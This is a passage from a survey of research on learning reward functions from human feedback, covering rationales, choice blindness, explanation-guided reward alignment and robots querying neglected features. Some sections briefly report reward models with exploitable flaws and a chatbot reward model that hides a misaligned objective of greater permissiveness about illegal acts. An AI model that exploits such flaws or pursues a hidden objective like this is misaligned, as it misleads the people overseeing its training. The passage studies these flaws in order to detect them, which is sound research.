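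This resembles EXPAND's invariance loss, except that it uses a sentence instead of boxes. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero is simpler, but it worked poorly with GPT-4o's masks because one mistake removes information completely. With a penalty, the learner can still use a wrongly masked number if the demonstrations strongly support it.

The mask applies to raw measurements, not to the features people have in mind. Distance from the laptop depends on the hand's position, so the mask must keep the hand's height. The reward could still wrongly depend on height alone, and the demonstrations have to rule that out.

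An instruction may be incomplete. If someone says only "Stay away", GPT-5 compares their demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. A detour around the table suggests that they meant "Stay away from the table". The list of possible meanings included the intended one 76.4 percent of the time. Of the numbers that the masks kept, 53 percent were relevant with the vague instructions, 71 percent after clarification, and 79 percent with clear instructions.

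In simulation, the researchers built 242 preferences from five features, each of which the user could like, dislike or ignore. An earlier method that simply gave the instruction to the reward network needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match Masked IRL. In the test with vague instructions, Masked IRL with clarification also did best on new preferences. However, the researchers trained it on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so typical results could be worse.

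They then collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real arm from two experts. They used each learned reward to choose among test trajectories and measured how far the choice fell short of the best one. The average shortfall was 44.8 percent smaller than with the earlier method when they used GPT-4o's masks, and 59.4 percent smaller when they used perfect masks. The experts moved the arm to match an assigned preference, which makes them easier to learn from than ordinary users, but their movements were still less regular than a simulator's.

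### Written reasons and language models

Developers also use comparisons to train language models such as chatbots. Annotators choose the better of two answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. Some reward models are language models that write an assessment before giving a verdict, and they can reach the right verdict for a poor reason.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters. Human experts preferred one answer, partly because it kept to the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same answer but praised its emoji and layout, and gave none of the experts' four reasons. The larger o3 gave three of them.

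The researchers tested whether written reasons improve training. They took comparisons and experts' explanations from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. They then trained reward models of two sizes in two ways, changing only the training signal. In one version, the model received 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. In the other, it received a score for a right verdict based on how well its reasons matched the experts'.

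The score depends on the order of the reasons. Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the model lists three, of which the first and third match the experts'. At the first match, all of the model's reasons so far are correct (1/1), and at the second, two out of three are (2/3). Adding these fractions and dividing by the experts' four reasons gives a score of (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the second and third reasons matched instead, the score would be (1/2 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.29. The model therefore scores highest when it lists the experts' reasons first. If its verdict is wrong, the score is zero regardless of the reasons.

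| | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on two benchmarks, smaller model | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Average accuracy on two benchmarks, larger model | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| Share of experts' reasons matched (0.25 before training) | 0.21 | 0.37 |

Training on verdicts alone made the models' reasons less like the experts', even as their verdicts improved. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. When the training signal included written reasons, that share fell almost to zero. A chatbot trained with the larger reward model also benefited, scoring 69 instead of 62 on a creative-writing test.

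Rewarding the model only for its reasons, and not for its verdicts, failed because its verdicts then contradicted its reasons. Both were necessary, as in PREDILECT's Cheetah test.

These reasons are expensive because experts have to write them. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (2024) reports gains from using reasons generated by a language model instead. But *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* found that even the best models it tested matched only about 40 percent of the experts' reasons, so generated reasons may teach a different standard from the experts'.

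Collecting reasons for only some comparisons would be cheaper, and it worked for ReCouPLe. But in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a worse result. They gave a reward model a bonus when its critique resembled the human one. When they offered the bonus only for comparisons that had a human critique, the model did worse than one trained on verdicts alone. They attribute this to the inconsistent reward. The tasks may also explain why the result differs from ReCouPLe's, since one sentence explained every choice between cubes, whereas each pair of chatbot answers needs its own explanation.

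They trained another model on the human critiques to predict the bonus for the remaining comparisons. The full method raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6 to 63.4 percent. The paper gives the second average as 64.8 percent, but the seven scores it lists don't support that figure.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

All of these methods assume that a written reason reflects what led to the choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this assumption with 50 people who compared chatbot answers and justified their choices. In four of each person's comparisons, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected and stated that they had chosen it. People missed 91 percent of these swaps.

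One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with Venus. The page then swapped in the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Other justifications still matched the original choice, so some people remembered their reasons without noticing the swap.

The experiment doesn't show that people's reasons are wrong when nobody deceives them. In the home-choice studies by Morris and colleagues, people described their priorities fairly well. But Wu's participants could write a plausible reason for whichever answer was in front of them, and these reasons were no shorter than genuine ones and took no less time to write. PREDILECT, too, kept the chosen video on the screen while people explained their choice, so some may have described what they saw rather than why they chose it.

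A mistaken reason could do more damage than a missing one. Without a reason, the learner can still assign probability to both speed and lane changes as the cause of the preference. But if the passenger rejects a drive because it weaved and then writes "it was slower", ReCouPLe's equality variant would push the learner to attribute the whole preference to speed.

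## Having the learner explain its reward so that a person can approve or reject it

In the methods so far, the person has to work out what was wrong. The learner can instead report what its reward depends on and let the person approve or reject the report. Recognizing a wrong reason may be easier than stating the right one. A report can reveal errors that haven't yet affected the agent's behavior, since a learned reward can fit all its data and still be wrong about new situations. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people also teach more efficiently when they can see what an agent hasn't understood.

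*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a car that learns from drives in which the driver always stops for people walking dogs. The data contain no dog without a person, and four different rewards fit the data equally well.

| Reward for stopping | Person with dogs | Person alone | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For people | stops | stops | drives on | drives on |
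| Only for people with dogs | stops | drives on | drives on | drives on |
| For people or dogs (intended) | stops | stops | stops | drives on |
| For any object | stops | stops | stops | stops |

If the car learns the second reward, it may not stop for a stray dog. More drives on the same streets won't help if every dog there has an owner beside it.

### One round of questions

REVEALE, the method of Mahmud and colleagues, works as follows.

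1. The learner fits a reward to comparisons between trajectories, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
2. A person, the *tester*, asks it to explain the reward at a particular state from the training data.
3. The learner reports the reward and a *feature attribution*, a number for each feature's influence on that reward.
4. The tester approves or rejects the explanation. After a rejection, the tester either supplies the right attribution or chooses between the rejected explanation and one from another reward that fits the data.
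5. The learner fits a new reward to the comparisons and the tester's answers together, and the questions start again. They end when a reward passes every test.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), gives numbers for the dog example. When asked about a person with dogs, the car reports contributions of 0.25 from the pedestrian, 0.15 from the dogs, 0.5 from the combination and 0.1 from other objects. If these simply add up, a person with dogs counts for 0.90 and a dog alone for 0.15. The tester can then see that the car gives dogs too little weight, even without having thought of a stray dog.

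The learner can calculate attributions in several ways. The *gradient* is the rate at which the reward changes as each feature increases. Mahmud and colleagues define a *saliency map* as the absolute value of the gradient for each feature. LIME, an existing method, fits a linear formula to the reward at many states close to the one being explained.

The tester chooses which states to ask about, or they are chosen at random. Unlike the robot in the study by Merker and colleagues, the learner does not point to the features it is least sure of.

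### What each answer rules out

For a linear reward, the gradient is the list of weights. Suppose the passenger from the highway example has true weights of 0.4 for speed and −0.3 for lane changes. After the passenger chooses the steady drive over the weaving one, the learner reports weights of −0.4 for speed and 0 for lane changes, and the passenger rejects them.

If the passenger then supplies the right attribution, the learner keeps only rewards whose explanation points in exactly the same direction. This determines the weights except for their overall size.

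If the passenger instead chooses between two explanations, the learner keeps only rewards whose explanation is closer to the chosen one. Suppose the alternative happens to be the true reward. With closeness measured by the angle between explanations, the passenger's choice of it leaves the condition

3 × w(speed) > w(lane changes)

This still allows for a passenger who likes both speed and lane changes. But the passenger's earlier choice of the steady drive requires that −1.5 × w(speed) − 4 × w(lane changes) ≥ 0. Every pair of weights that meets both conditions has a negative weight on lane changes, so the passenger must dislike them. Together, the two answers rule out about three quarters of all possible directions.

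Approving an explanation that is only approximately right is risky, because REVEALE treats an approved explanation as if the tester had supplied it. For linear rewards, it then assigns zero probability to every reward with a different explanation. If a passenger approves weights of 0.4 and −0.2 because they seem close enough, REVEALE rules out the passenger's true weights.

For neural networks, Mahmud and colleagues turn these strict conditions into a penalty during training:

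loss = comparison loss + λ × explanation loss

When the tester has supplied an attribution, the explanation loss is the distance between it and the network's own. When the tester has chosen between two explanations, it is

−log [exp(−α × D₁) / (exp(−α × D₁) + exp(−α × D₂))]

where D₁ is the distance from the network's explanation to the chosen one, D₂ is the distance to the rejected one, and α sets how strictly the network must follow the choice. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with closeness in place of reward. A mistaken answer makes the true reward look worse but doesn't exclude it.

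### Seven answers in theory

Mahmud and colleagues prove that a single gradient explanation from the tester removes all ambiguity from a linear reward, because the gradient is the reward's weight vector. This assumes the tester already knows the weights, in which case they could write the reward function themselves. If the tester gave a saliency map instead, it would show the sizes of the weights, 0.4 and 0.3, but not their signs. That would leave four possible rewards, or up to 2^d for d features.

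The gradient of a linear reward is also the same at every state, so the tester learns nothing new about the weights by asking about a second state. The choice of test states, which matters for neural networks, therefore doesn't affect these explanations.

Choosing between two explanations is more realistic. To remove x percent of the possible rewards on average, Mahmud and colleagues calculate that the tester needs to make

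k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

choices, which is about seven for 99 percent. The reasoning is that each choice halves what remains. They note that this treats the explanations as random vectors, which may not hold in practice. The learner draws both explanations from rewards that fit the same comparisons, so the two may well agree on much of what matters.

Even with random vectors, seven choices are too few when the reward has only a few features. With two features, each choice draws a line through the origin, and seven lines cut the plane into 14 wedges, not 128. The true weights are more likely to lie in a wide wedge than in a narrow one, so if every direction is equally likely at the start, one eighth of them remain on average after seven choices. Getting down to 1 percent takes 99 choices. The formula becomes more accurate as features are added. With five features, seven choices leave about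 3 percent of directions, compared with the predicted 0.8 percent.

A choice between two explanations gives at most one bit of information, just like a choice between two drives. The advantage of explanations is that they can differ on a feature that never varies in the drives.

### Five simulated tasks

Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE on five tasks whose training data contained a gap or a misleading pattern. In WaterWorld, water always covered the same squares during training but appeared elsewhere in the tests. DogWalk is the dog example. LavaLand, which comes from the work on inverse reward design, has no lava in the training data. In a route-planning task, roads with good mobile coverage tended to have bad accident records. In CoinRush, coins and enemies had fixed colors that changed in the tests. The first three tasks have linear rewards, and the other two use neural networks. The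 researchers repeated the experiments with 60 random seeds, each with its own dataset.

They first tested whether more data would be enough, using between 2 and 2,048 trajectories. Accuracy on new situations stopped rising after 128 trajectories for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks, because the extra trajectories came from the same source and had the same gaps. They then added choices between explanations. Accuracy peaked at 64 choices for linear rewards and 256 for neural networks, far more than seven.

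The table shows the average reward that agents earned in the test environments.

| | WaterWorld | DogWalk | LavaLand | Route planning | CoinRush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | −6.33 | −4.19 | −7.72 | −6.20 | 0.00 |
| Choices between gradients | 2.00 | −2.01 | −2.50 | −4.41 | 29.11 |
| Choices between saliency maps | 2.00 | −15.6 | −5.50 | −4.51 | 28.57 |
| Best possible | 2.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.58 | 29.34 |

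With gradients, the agents' average result was the best possible or close to it in four of the five tasks. Individual results could be worse, and the worst in CoinRush was 17.7.

Saliency maps worked perfectly in WaterWorld, where the learner only had to find out whether the water or its location was the problem. In DogWalk, the agent did much worse with them than with no explanations. The maps showed that dogs mattered but not whether the car should avoid them, and the tester had no way to correct the sign of the dogs' effect on the reward. The result was the same −15.6 even when the tester provided exact saliency maps.

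Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot could only be cautious about lava. REVEALE can get evidence about it, but only because lava is already on the list of features.

These results show what explanations can add when the answers are reliable. Mahmud and colleagues report no tests with human testers, and they leave to future work any guarantees for testers who make mistakes. They also assume that the tester and the learner judge the similarity of two explanations the same way. A person would have to decide which of two lists of numbers better matches what they want.

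The comparison with extra data was also an easy test for explanations, since none of the additional trajectories filled the gaps. A stronger baseline would have used comparisons between simulated drives with a stray dog or a patch of lava, which put nobody at risk. Mahmud and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee every new situation, and explanations have a real advantage there. But a tester who does think of a stray dog doesn't need an attribution, because they can check directly whether the learned reward favors stopping in that situation.

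### When an accurate explanation misleads

A neural network's gradient depends on the state and can lead the tester to infer the wrong reward. Let p be 1 if a person is present and d be 1 if a dog is present. A reward for stopping for either is p + d − p × d, and a reward for stopping only when both are present is p × d. Suppose the network has no separate input for the combination, and the tester asks about the familiar scene, in which both are present.

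| | Gradient for the person | Gradient for the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for people or dogs (intended) | 0 | 0 |
| Stop only for people with dogs | 1 | 1 |

Both explanations are accurate. Under the intended reward, removing the dog changes nothing as long as the person is there. But a tester who wants the car to take dogs into account would probably reject the intended reward and approve the other reward. LIME would not help if it gave equal weight to all four combinations of person and dog, because it would assign 0.5 to each feature under either reward. DogWalk avoids this problem with a linear reward and a separate feature for a person with a dog.

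An attribution can also fail to describe what determines the score in larger networks. *reward-lens* (2026) presents software for examining the reward models used to train chatbots. On two production reward models, linear attribution did not predict which parts had a causal effect.

One remedy is to test an explanation by changing the feature it names. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models that score chatbot answers. A language model compares two answers and suggests behaviors that might explain why one scored higher. The method then adds the suggested behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall.

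Across three reward models, 35 to 38 percent of GPT-4o's explanations passed both checks. When He and colleagues then trained smaller language models to prefer explanations that had passed over ones that had failed, this brought the share to between 38 and 48 percent. Some failures may come from clumsy rewriting, but a person who approved these explanations because they sounded reasonable would often have approved a wrong one.

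The explanations were still good enough to help correct a reward model. He and colleagues collected behaviors that seemed unrelated to answer quality and added them to answers that people had rejected. They then trained the reward model to keep ranking those answers below the preferred ones. The corrected models did better on tests of exploitable flaws and kept most of their general accuracy. This procedure doesn't require a person's approval, but a person or program must still decide which behaviors are irrelevant.

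### Two trajectories and their rewards

The learner can also show how it scores different behavior, instead of giving attributions. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) pairs a stretch of the agent's behavior with an alternative that starts in the same state, and gives the average reward per step for each. In the paper's example, a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving toward the other lane, so the viewer may conclude that the reward discourages swerving.

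On the highway, the original reward would give the steady drive an average of 0.20 per step and the weaving drive 0.32. A passenger could immediately see that the ranking is wrong. To tell whether the reward favors weaving itself or the speed that comes with it, they would need a second pair that includes the faster drive in a single lane.

A program has to find informative pairs among a huge number of possible ones. Wehner and colleagues score each pair on six criteria:

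- *validity*: the two rewards differ a lot
- *proximity*: the two trajectories are otherwise similar
- *diversity*: the pair differs from those already shown
- *state importance*: the trajectories split at a moment when the agent strongly favors some actions over others
- *realisticness*: the alternative earns a high reward, so an agent trained on that reward might plausibly do it
- *sparsity*: both trajectories are short

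The program puts each criterion on a scale from 0 to 1 and uses their weighted sum as the score. It considers every state of the original trajectory as a possible starting point and searches for the alternative with the highest score. The better of two search methods took about 15 seconds per pair. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. The other method has the agent deviate three times and then follow its usual policy. It took five seconds but gave lower scores.

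Wehner and colleagues tested the pairs on a simulated agent that rescues people from a burning building and whose reward was learned from 1,000 demonstrations. Instead of a human reader, they used a neural network, which they trained on 800 pairs to predict the rewards of new trajectories and the difference in reward between the two trajectories in a pair. With pairs from the tree search, its predictions had a correlation of up to 0.60 with the learned reward, so they accounted for at most 36 percent of the variation. The network learned much less from randomly chosen pairs.

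A person would have a harder task than the network, which received 46 ready-made measurements of each trajectory, such as the time spent using an item, and nobody would study 800 pairs. Wehner and colleagues also chose the weights of the six criteria by trying 30 random sets and keeping the one that helped the network learn the most. Putting more weight on short trajectories barely helped the network, but they note that people can compare only a few features at once and may benefit from shorter trajectories. They acknowledge that their experiments don't prove that the pairs inform people.

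### Whether people recognize the wrong goal

More recent studies have tested people directly, with mostly discouraging results. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to lose a life as fast as possible. One hundred people saw a scene from the game with an explanation of an agent's behavior and chose which of the four goals it was pursuing, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

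| What people saw | Correct answers | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.48 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 3.25 |
| Saliency map for its next action | 22.5% | 2.98 |

The saliency maps misled people. For every goal, people's most common answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people considered important for a given goal differed from those the neural network used.

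The chart of expected rewards comes closest to explaining the reward itself. It worked best for the agent that was trying to lose. People identified that goal 50.5 percent of the time, compared with an average of about 30 percent for the other three goals. Towers and colleagues attribute this to the losing agent being the only one with negative rewards. As in DogWalk, the sign of the reward was the most useful part of the explanation.

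People's confidence poorly predicted their accuracy. Those who felt very confident after reading a description of the next action were correct only 21 percent of the time. Ratings of how easy or understandable an explanation was didn't predict accuracy either, so a tester's feeling that they understand a reward is weak evidence that they do.

The task differed from REVEALE's because most of the explanations were about the agent's choices, and a video of one situation may have revealed the goal without any explanation of the reward. Choosing from four described goals is also easier than finding an unknown flaw.

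Simplifying an explanation can also make the reward harder to understand correctly. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff*, Sanneman and Tucker (2023) showed participants reward explanations simplified to different degrees, then asked them to rank the features by importance and pick the best demonstration. Participants did worse when the explanation distorted the reward more.

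Even experts who can read the whole reward function benefit from help in judging it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between reward functions. Some choices came with a score for how closely each function's ranking of behavior matched a person's. The score raised the practitioners' success rate in choosing rewards that produced good policies by 41 percent and reduced their mental workload. It can reveal that a reward function has a problem, but it doesn't identify the faulty feature.

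Well-chosen examples can also help. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent that collected colored balls and avoided lava. After each round, a program switched the agent to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections. In three of the four groups, participants saw the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to accept the change.

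When the new policy was worse overall, people who saw both policies on the board they had just corrected noticed only 42.0 percent of the time. People who saw the board where the two policies' scores differed most judged correctly 72.7 percent of the time. Yet the first group rated the demonstrations as better at showing the effect of their feedback.

The program needed the true reward to find that board. A real learner doesn't have the true reward, but it could look for a situation in which two candidate rewards lead to the most different behavior. The person might not care about that difference, though.

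An explanation can also leave out the part that the person would have rejected. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes a program that breaks a chatbot's reward into a short list of objectives in plain language. The program finds answers whose reward the current list predicts badly, and a language model suggests what the list is missing. The program then adds the suggestion that most reduces the prediction error, provided that other language models can score answers on it consistently and those scores follow a steady trend during training.

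In one test, the reward model was supposed to make a chatbot more helpful. The program's list of objectives included clear and specific advice, with a weight of 0.35, and greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts, with a weight of 0.08. A reviewer could easily object to the permissiveness, but the program found a misaligned objective in only 58.8 percent of 34 trials. Simpler methods that also weren't given a list of objectives to start from found one in at most 20.6 percent.

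Chen and colleagues also chose sample answers to illustrate each objective. With these samples, people identified the right objective from four options 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 25.5 percent with random samples. A reviewer therefore has to rely mainly on the written description, which in about four out of ten trials contained nothing misaligned to reject.

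## Having the robot say which features it is unsure about

In REVEALE, the tester decides which parts of a learned reward to question. The learner could instead identify the features its teacher has probably neglected and ask about those. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe one such method, ASQ (Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*.

In the paper's example, a robot arm learns to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. A person teaches it by guiding the arm by hand. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. A standard learner infers from this variation that the laptop doesn't matter, and the robot may later carry the coffee uncomfortably close to it.

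### Neglect or indifference

The laptop in this example is an *underspecified feature*, one that matters to the user but about which the teaching data contain little information. The usual model of demonstrations can't represent this, because it has a single rationality parameter β for everything the person does. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁ × w₁ × f₁ + β₂ × w₂ × f₂ + …)

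Here w₁ is the weight of feature f₁ in the person's true reward, and β₁ measures how reliably the demonstrations reflect that weight. As with a single β, only their product affects the predicted demonstrations, so a laptop weight of 0.6 with a β of 0.5 predicts the same demonstrations as a weight of 0.06 with a β of 5. If β is zero, every weight fits equally well. More demonstrations of the same kind therefore can't show whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it.

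Comparisons have the same problem. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proves that people's choices alone can't generally separate reward from attention. If people split almost evenly between two options, they may value both about equally, or they may have missed an important difference.

Uneven attention can even reverse the order of two options in a learned ranking. Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and people notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other differences. They choose A over B 60 percent of the time, A over C 60 percent and B over C 88 percent. The majority choice is correct for every pair, but if each pair appears 100 times, B wins 128 comparisons and A wins 120. A learner that uses the Bradley-Terry formula therefore ranks B above A.

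### Measuring how much each feature varies

ASQ assumes that people are consistent about whatever they attend to. *Shades of Success* (2026) describes earlier robot-learning methods based on the same idea, which use consistency across demonstrations to find the relevant variables and track how their importance changes during a task. ASQ is simpler in that it treats attention to a feature as either present or absent for a whole teaching session.

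The program calculates each feature's variance across the demonstrations. These variances are hard to interpret on their own, because features have different units and some vary more than others whatever the teacher does. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate teachers in advance to learn what variance to expect. For every possible subset of the features, they create a simulated teacher who attends only to that subset and gives 20 demonstrations. They repeatedly draw 10 of the 20 demonstrations and calculate each feature's variance. This gives two reference distributions for each feature, one for teachers who attended to it and one for teachers who ignored it.

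Here is an invented example with five demonstrations.

| | Cup tilt | Distance to the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the demonstrations | 2, 3, 2, 4, 3 degrees | 10, 35, 20, 45, 15 cm |
| Variance | 0.7 | 212.5 |
| Likelihood of this variance if the teacher attended to the feature | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood of this variance if the teacher ignored it | 0.05 | 0.4 |

There are four hypotheses about what the teacher ignored. Multiplying the likelihoods gives 0.24 for the laptop alone, 0.06 for neither feature, 0.02 for both and 0.005 for the tilt alone. If all four were equally likely at the start, the probability that the teacher ignored only the laptop is 74 percent. ASQ selects the most probable hypothesis.

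A table may also hold an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. The arm's distance to them varies widely because nobody cares about it, and questions about it would waste the teacher's time. Before the variance test, the language model GPT-5.2 filters the features one at a time, using a description of the task. It keeps a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to often lead to a clearly bad outcome. Removing four of eight features also cuts the number of hypotheses from 256 to 16.

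This filter determines much of what counts as unimportant, based on what matters to a typical person. If someone has an unusual concern, such as keeping the arm away from the fork, the robot would never ask about it.

The variance test can also miss a neglected feature. Merker and colleagues point out that a feature may be underspecified because it hardly changed during teaching, for instance if an obstacle always stood at the edge of the workspace. Its variance would then be small, and the test could wrongly classify the feature as carefully taught.

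### Keeping old and new demonstrations apart

Once ASQ has identified the laptop, the robot tells the person that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. This request is meant to reveal whether the person overlooked the laptop or doesn't care about it. A person who cares about the laptop should show it in the new demonstrations, but if the distance still varies at random while they are thinking about it, the learner can conclude that the weight on that distance is close to zero.

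However, a person who focuses on the laptop may become careless about the cup. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) deals with a similar problem in physical corrections, where someone who pushes a robot arm often changes features they didn't mean to. Its method estimates which single feature the person intended to correct at each moment and updates only that feature's weight.

ASQ instead sets β low for the laptop and high for the other features in the original demonstrations, and does the reverse in the new ones. The learner then looks for the one set of weights that best explains both sets.

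To illustrate the effect, suppose every demonstration either keeps the cup upright or tilts it, and either stays clear of the laptop or passes close by. Both features have a true weight of 1, and β is 3 for a feature the person attends to and 0 for one they ignore. The person then gets an attended feature right 95 percent of the time and an ignored one 50 percent. Suppose also that there are ten original demonstrations and three new ones, and that their average results match these percentages.

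| | Estimated weight on tilt | Estimated weight on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations pooled, β = 3 throughout | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Separate β values for each set | 1 | 1 |

The pooled learner values the upright cup four times as much as the laptop, although the person cares about them equally.

Separate β values help only if people do focus on the features the robot names. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) used one β for each type of feedback and found that overestimating it did much more harm than underestimating it, because the learner then treated people's mistakes as preferences. ASQ's high and low values were tuned on simulated teachers, so the high value would be too high for a real person who disregards the robot's request.

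### Twelve people and a real arm

Merker and colleagues first tested ASQ on a simulated arm with four relevant features: the cup's tilt, the arm's height above the table, and its distances from a laptop and a person. Simulated teachers gave ten demonstrations in which they ignored one or two of the features, then up to five more about whatever the program requested. The researchers measured *normalized reward*, the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest, divided by the range of true rewards in the test set.

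ASQ did better than requests about randomly chosen features in all four cases where teachers neglected one feature. It also did better when they neglected two, though by how much depended on the pair. When they neglected height, the reward was already high before any new demonstrations, because trajectories that were good on the other three features also happened to keep the arm low.

In the human study, 12 people with moderate experience of robots taught a real robot arm under three conditions, in varying order. In the *unguided* condition, they heard only a request to show the robot how to move the mug to the edge of the table. In the *rollout* condition, they first watched the robot act on the reward it had learned so far. In the *explanation* condition, they heard which feature the robot was uncertain about. An experimenter read the requests aloud.

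After a practice round about the cup's tilt, each participant gave three demonstrations for a task in which the neglected feature was the distance to a person and three for a task in which it was the distance to the laptop. The learner combined these with a fixed set of original demonstrations. At this stage, it used separate β values only in the explanation condition, where there was reason to assume that participants were focusing on the named feature.

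| | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in normalized reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | 0.021 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Average length of a demonstration | 17.3 s | 14.6 s | 16.6 s |
| People who preferred this condition | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Tasks in which people reported emphasizing the neglected feature (of 24) | 20 | 15 | 23 |
| Tasks in which they reported emphasizing only that feature | 0 | 1 | 12 |

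Only the explanation condition improved the reward, and it differed significantly from the other two. The improvement was small, about 2 percent of the range between the worst and best test trajectories. Workload and length did not differ significantly between conditions. Merker and colleagues had expected explanations to reduce workload, but guiding the arm takes the same physical effort regardless of what the person is thinking about.

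People who preferred the rollout liked having a concrete path they could repair, and one said a small change to an existing trajectory was easier to teach. Some who preferred the explanation liked having only one thing to concentrate on. One of the two who preferred no guidance said knowing what confused the robot made them think harder about how to convey the correction.

### Where the improvement came from

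In the explanation condition, unlike in the others, people heard what the robot was uncertain about and the learner used separate β values. Merker and colleagues checked how much each difference contributed.

When the researchers learned from the explained demonstrations without separate β values, the reward changed by −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. Separate values therefore accounted for 0.038 of the 0.039 difference between the explanation and unguided conditions. With separate values in all three conditions, the explanation condition still did slightly better, but the differences were no longer significant. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the explanation itself.

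Much of the benefit therefore came from the learner's information about people's attention, namely which feature they neglected in the original demonstrations and which they focused on in the new ones. Only the second depends on the robot giving an explanation. Even if the robot had asked for new demonstrations without saying why, a learner could lower β for the laptop in the original demonstrations after the variance test and treat all features equally in the new ones. Merker and colleagues compared full weighting with no weighting, so their results don't show how well this intermediate version would work.

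Unguided teaching might have worked well here because teachers reported emphasizing the neglected feature, along with others, in 20 of 24 tasks. The experimenters had told everyone all four objectives at the start and repeated them before each condition. At home, nobody would remind the teacher about the laptop, so an explanation could help more.

Explanations changed how people taught. When the robot said it was unsure about the distance to the person, the distance to the laptop varied 3.4 times as much between participants as in the unguided condition. The cup's tilt and height also varied more. This fits the assumption behind the separate β values, that people pay less attention to the features the robot doesn't name.

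However, the average distance to the named object hardly changed. On the study's scale, it went from 0.412 to 0.418 for the person and from 0.378 to 0.380 for the laptop. The request was ambiguous, so some participants demonstrated a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others stayed as far away as they could. The robot had named a feature without showing what it was doing wrong. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a visualization, which might also suit the people who preferred the rollout.

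The study did not test the diagnosis, because the experimenters chose the neglected features and the robot always named the right one. The simulations applied the variance test to the same kind of artificial teacher that had produced its reference distributions, but real teachers may be inconsistent for many other reasons. The study also did not test whether a request can reveal that someone does not care about an objective, since all participants had been told to care about all four.

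### Comparisons aimed at the neglected feature

ASQ asks people to repeat the kind of teaching in which they neglected something the first time. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, published in October 2026, Merker and colleagues keep its diagnosis but have the robot produce the trajectories, so the person only has to choose between them. This may also give better information. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people make many mistakes, although demonstrations are more informative when people are reliable.

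The usual method, as in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), is to form a belief about the reward from demonstrations and then refine it with comparisons. If the demonstrations neglected the laptop, the learner starts with a wrong belief about it and has to use its first questions to correct that belief.

Merker and colleagues replace this belief with an *informed prior*. They approximate the belief with a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve extended to several weights, and then edit that Gaussian according to the diagnosis. The weights in this example are invented, and the number after ± is the standard deviation.

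| Feature | Diagnosis | Belief from demonstrations | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the cup upright | Well taught | 0.70 ± 0.20 | 0.70 ± 0.20 |
| Distance to the laptop | Neglected | 0.05 ± 0.20 | Flat |
| Distance to an apple | Irrelevant | 0.20 ± 0.20 | 0 ± 0.20 |

The learner keeps what it has learned about the cup. It treats all values of the laptop's weight as equally likely, as long as the squares of all the weights sum to at most 1. The apple received some weight because the demonstrations happened to avoid it, and the prior pulls that weight back toward zero. GPT-5.2 judges each feature's relevance ten times, and the pull is weaker when its answers disagree. If only six of the ten answers called the apple irrelevant, the prior's standard deviation would be 0.26.

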